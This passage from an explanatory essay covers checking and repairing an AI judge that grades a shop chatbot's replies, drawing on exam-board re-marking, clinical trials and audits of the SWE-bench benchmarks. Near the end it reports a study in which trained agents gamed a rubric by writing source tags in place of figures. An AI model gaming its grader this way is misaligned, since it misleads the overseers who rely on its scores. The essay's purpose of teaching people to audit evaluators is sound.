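Here π₀ is the normal rate, and the last fraction cannot exceed 1. With a normal rate of 10% and evidence halfway to the threshold, the stronger judge scores 55% of items. In tests where the decline was limited to one topic, this method cost 21% to 28% as much as having the stronger judge score everything, but it took longer to detect the decline. On the faintest changes, it did no better than a fixed rate with the same budget.

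Waiting for confirmation also has a drawback, because the judge keeps issuing verdicts in the meantime. A shop that sends 10,000 replies a month sends about 670 in two days. If the judge's error rate has risen by 8 percentage points, about 53 more of those replies get the wrong verdict. That may be tolerable when the usual mistake costs the shop only postage. If the judge were approving medical doses, step 2 should come first, as it does for examiners, and confirmation should happen while the judge is paused.

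### Overloaded reviewers and interested owners

If staff need two minutes to check a reply, approving all of them takes about 11 hours a day. The better way to reduce this is for staff to check only the drafts the judge passes at first, since a failed draft isn't sent until someone looks at it. Checking only a sample could halve the work, but it would let drafts the judge wrongly passed through again.

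Shortages of reviewers have led exam boards to break rules. Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* on the exam board Pearson sets out Ofqual's requirement that competent people with no personal interest in the outcome carry out reviews of marking. Camden's *OCR becomes second exam board to breach re-mark rules* reports that another board, OCR, broke the rules on who could do reviews in 2017 and 2018 because it was short of examiners. OCR paid schools and colleges nearly £15,000 in compensation.

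Adding more reviewers would not make their decisions final. Staufenberg's *Examiners disagree on review marks in 72% of sample scripts* describes an Ofqual trial in which examiners gave different marks to the same papers nearly three-quarters of the time. Agreeing on an exact mark on a long scale is much harder than agreeing on whether a reply states the right deadline. Still, to check its reviewers, the shop should slip some replies with known faults into their queue, as exam boards do with examiners.

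The head of customer service owns the judge specification and benefits when more of the chatbot's drafts pass. The owner will want to investigate quickly if the judge becomes harsher, because that creates work and complaints, but has less reason to if it becomes lenient, because that makes the department look good. Clinical trials have a similar problem, because a site can enrol more patients if they seem more depressed. At the first visit in Sapko and colleagues' trial, the sites' own raters scored patients higher than the blind reviewers did in 39 of 58 cases, and lower in 13. Because of the owner's conflict of interest, the ladder lets the checker pause the judge without the owner's consent and requires the owner to get the checker's consent before restoring it.

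### Going back over 5,000 verdicts

Suppose the refund judge has issued 5,000 verdicts since its last clean check, and its error rate has risen from 4% to 12%. If the rate rose right after that check, about 600 verdicts are wrong, which is 400 more than the shop would have expected at the old rate. If the judge changed halfway through, the fault has added only about 200 errors. The anchor scores may show when the change happened.

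A human review of 200 verdicts, drawn at random from the 5,000, should find about 24 errors instead of 8. If the true error rate were still 4%, fewer than one in 100,000 such samples would contain 24 or more errors, so the review would settle whether the judge has got worse. It would give only a rough estimate of the number of extra errors, between about 175 and 625, because the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points. The review could miss a smaller rise. At an error rate of 6%, staff would expect to find 12 errors, but they would find at least that many about one time in ten even if the rate were still 4%.

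The sample also leaves most of the wrong verdicts uncorrected, since it contains only 24 of the 600. Reading all 5,000 replies at two minutes each would take one person about four weeks. If the shop has kept a working copy of the earlier judge, it can have that judge regrade everything, and staff can read only the replies on which the two judges differ. With pass/fail verdicts, two judges differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the old judge makes 200 errors and the new one 600, they differ on between 400 and 800 replies, including at least 400 of the new judge's errors. The random sample is still necessary for the mistakes that both judges make.

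The shop should tell customers before it finishes the review. A customer who was wrongly told she had 14 days to return a jacket, rather than 30, may still have time to return it if the shop writes soon enough. Engineers who trained the chatbot on the judge's verdicts and anyone who received the pass rate in a report also need to know.

A review may have to cover more cases than the first complaints suggest. Cassidy, in *'Erratic' marking deterred students*, reports that an experienced examiner for the Edexcel exam board, whose earlier work had been satisfactory, marked one year's religious studies papers with "no rhyme nor reason". After schools complained, the board extended its first re-mark to every candidate from nine schools and upgraded 340 results.

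### When the replacement fails too

A fallback can be as faulty as the grader it replaces. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which AI developers compared their models, uses test programs as graders instead of AI judges. For each task, the model writes a code change for a real software project, which must pass a fixed set of tests hidden from the model.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard to pass, so that figure doesn't apply to all 500, but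 the faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the set.

The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. These tests applied what would be called undeclared criteria in an AI judge.

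OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests the solutions were in their training data. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Others moved to SWE-bench Pro too, including the Center for AI Safety, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would use it.

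In July 2026, OpenAI audited the replacement and retracted its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the AI analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

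Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete work pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least a third of those must have counted as passes, even if every failure was on a broken task. Removing the failures known to be wrong would therefore not have been enough to correct a model's score.

OpenAI recommended the replacement in February after finding less evidence of leaked solutions in it, but didn't fully audit the tests until about five months later. A shop should test a fallback judge on all three criteria before choosing it, while the main judge is still working. It can't assume that last year's judge is still usable, because the provider may have withdrawn the model or the refund policy may have changed.

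### Repairing a judge without moving the standard

A repair should bring the judge back to its declared criteria. When the judge disagrees with the anchors, an engineer can easily change the standard by accident while appearing to fix the judge. This happens if they relabel or drop the disputed anchors, or lower the pass mark until the alarm stops. If the criteria really are wrong, their owner should approve a new version and announce the change.

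Adjusting a judge in good faith can also produce misleading scores. Suppose an engineer tries 20 new prompts on the same 100 anchors, and each prompt's true accuracy is 88%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average, by luck. The final test therefore needs a separate set of anchors that nobody uses until the repair is finished.

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested a version of this rule in a system that keeps revising its own evaluator. The evaluator combines small fault detectors, some of which are programs and others narrow questions to an AI model. An output passes if the combination finds no fault. As the system runs, it adds detectors, drops useless ones and tries new combinations, while an AI agent learns from the verdicts. Ten examples with reference answers guide the changes to the evaluator. A separate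 set, never used for those changes, measures the result.

Two safeguards tie the evaluator to the ten examples. The system rejects any evaluator that gives no usable verdict on them, and any that passes, fails or abstains on everything. When the researchers removed these safeguards in a report-writing task, the evaluator became useless in all three runs, passing 94% to 100% of the work it graded. The agents trained with it still did about as well as the others, apparently because practice alone helped. A team that looked only at the agent's progress would have missed the broken evaluator and might have used it to decide what to release.

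The safeguards did not prevent gaming. The report task required a tag beside each figure to show its source, and the scoring rubric counted tags. Agents learned to write the tag in place of the figure. At the worst point, about 30% of tags had no number beside them, but the rubric score had gone up. A stronger judge model that took no part in the training preferred the agents' original reports in 88% of the pairs it decided.

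Adding one detector for missing figures cut the empty tags to about 1%. But the outside judge still rated the new reports poorly because it treated the tags themselves as a formatting error. Zhang and colleagues then told it that the tags were required and had it judge the same reports again. The table shows how often it preferred the trained agents' reports to the originals.

| Reports | Outside judge not told about the tags | Outside judge told about the tags |
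|---|---|---|
| Before the new detector | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the new detector | 12.6% | 77.0% |

A dishonest owner would also rewrite a judge's instructions after an unwelcome result. The change here is defensible because the task required the tags from the start and the researchers published all four figures. Readers can therefore see that the new instructions alone raised the result by 39 points for reports that still had the fault.

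The evidence is limited to three runs per task and test sets of 40 to 48 items. The outside judge came from the same Claude family as the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots. The agents' training also seems to have used the locked set to decide when to undo a change, which may inflate the agents' scores on that set, though not the evaluator's.

For the refund judge, the checker should choose the pass mark for the locked set before the repair starts. Clinical trials also set pass marks in advance for human raters. Worldwide Clinical Trials (2016), a research company, retrained raters who fell below 80% agreement with the agreed scores for a recorded interview. The shop might require 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 10% of forbidden promises. A judge that misses 10% would have about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row, so the repaired judge could meet this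 standard by catching all the forbidden promises in a set of 29. It also has to pass nearly all the good replies mixed in with them.

If the repair doesn't pass, the engineers can try again, but the checker should use new locked cases. A judge that hasn't passed within 30 days should be retired, because by then the fallback has in practice become the judge and needs its own owner, anchors and specification. The checker's work should get the same scrutiny as the judge's. After the exam board AQA failed to mark part of its 2010 papers properly, Ofqual (2011) also asked the inquiry to assess how well the regulators had overseen the marking.
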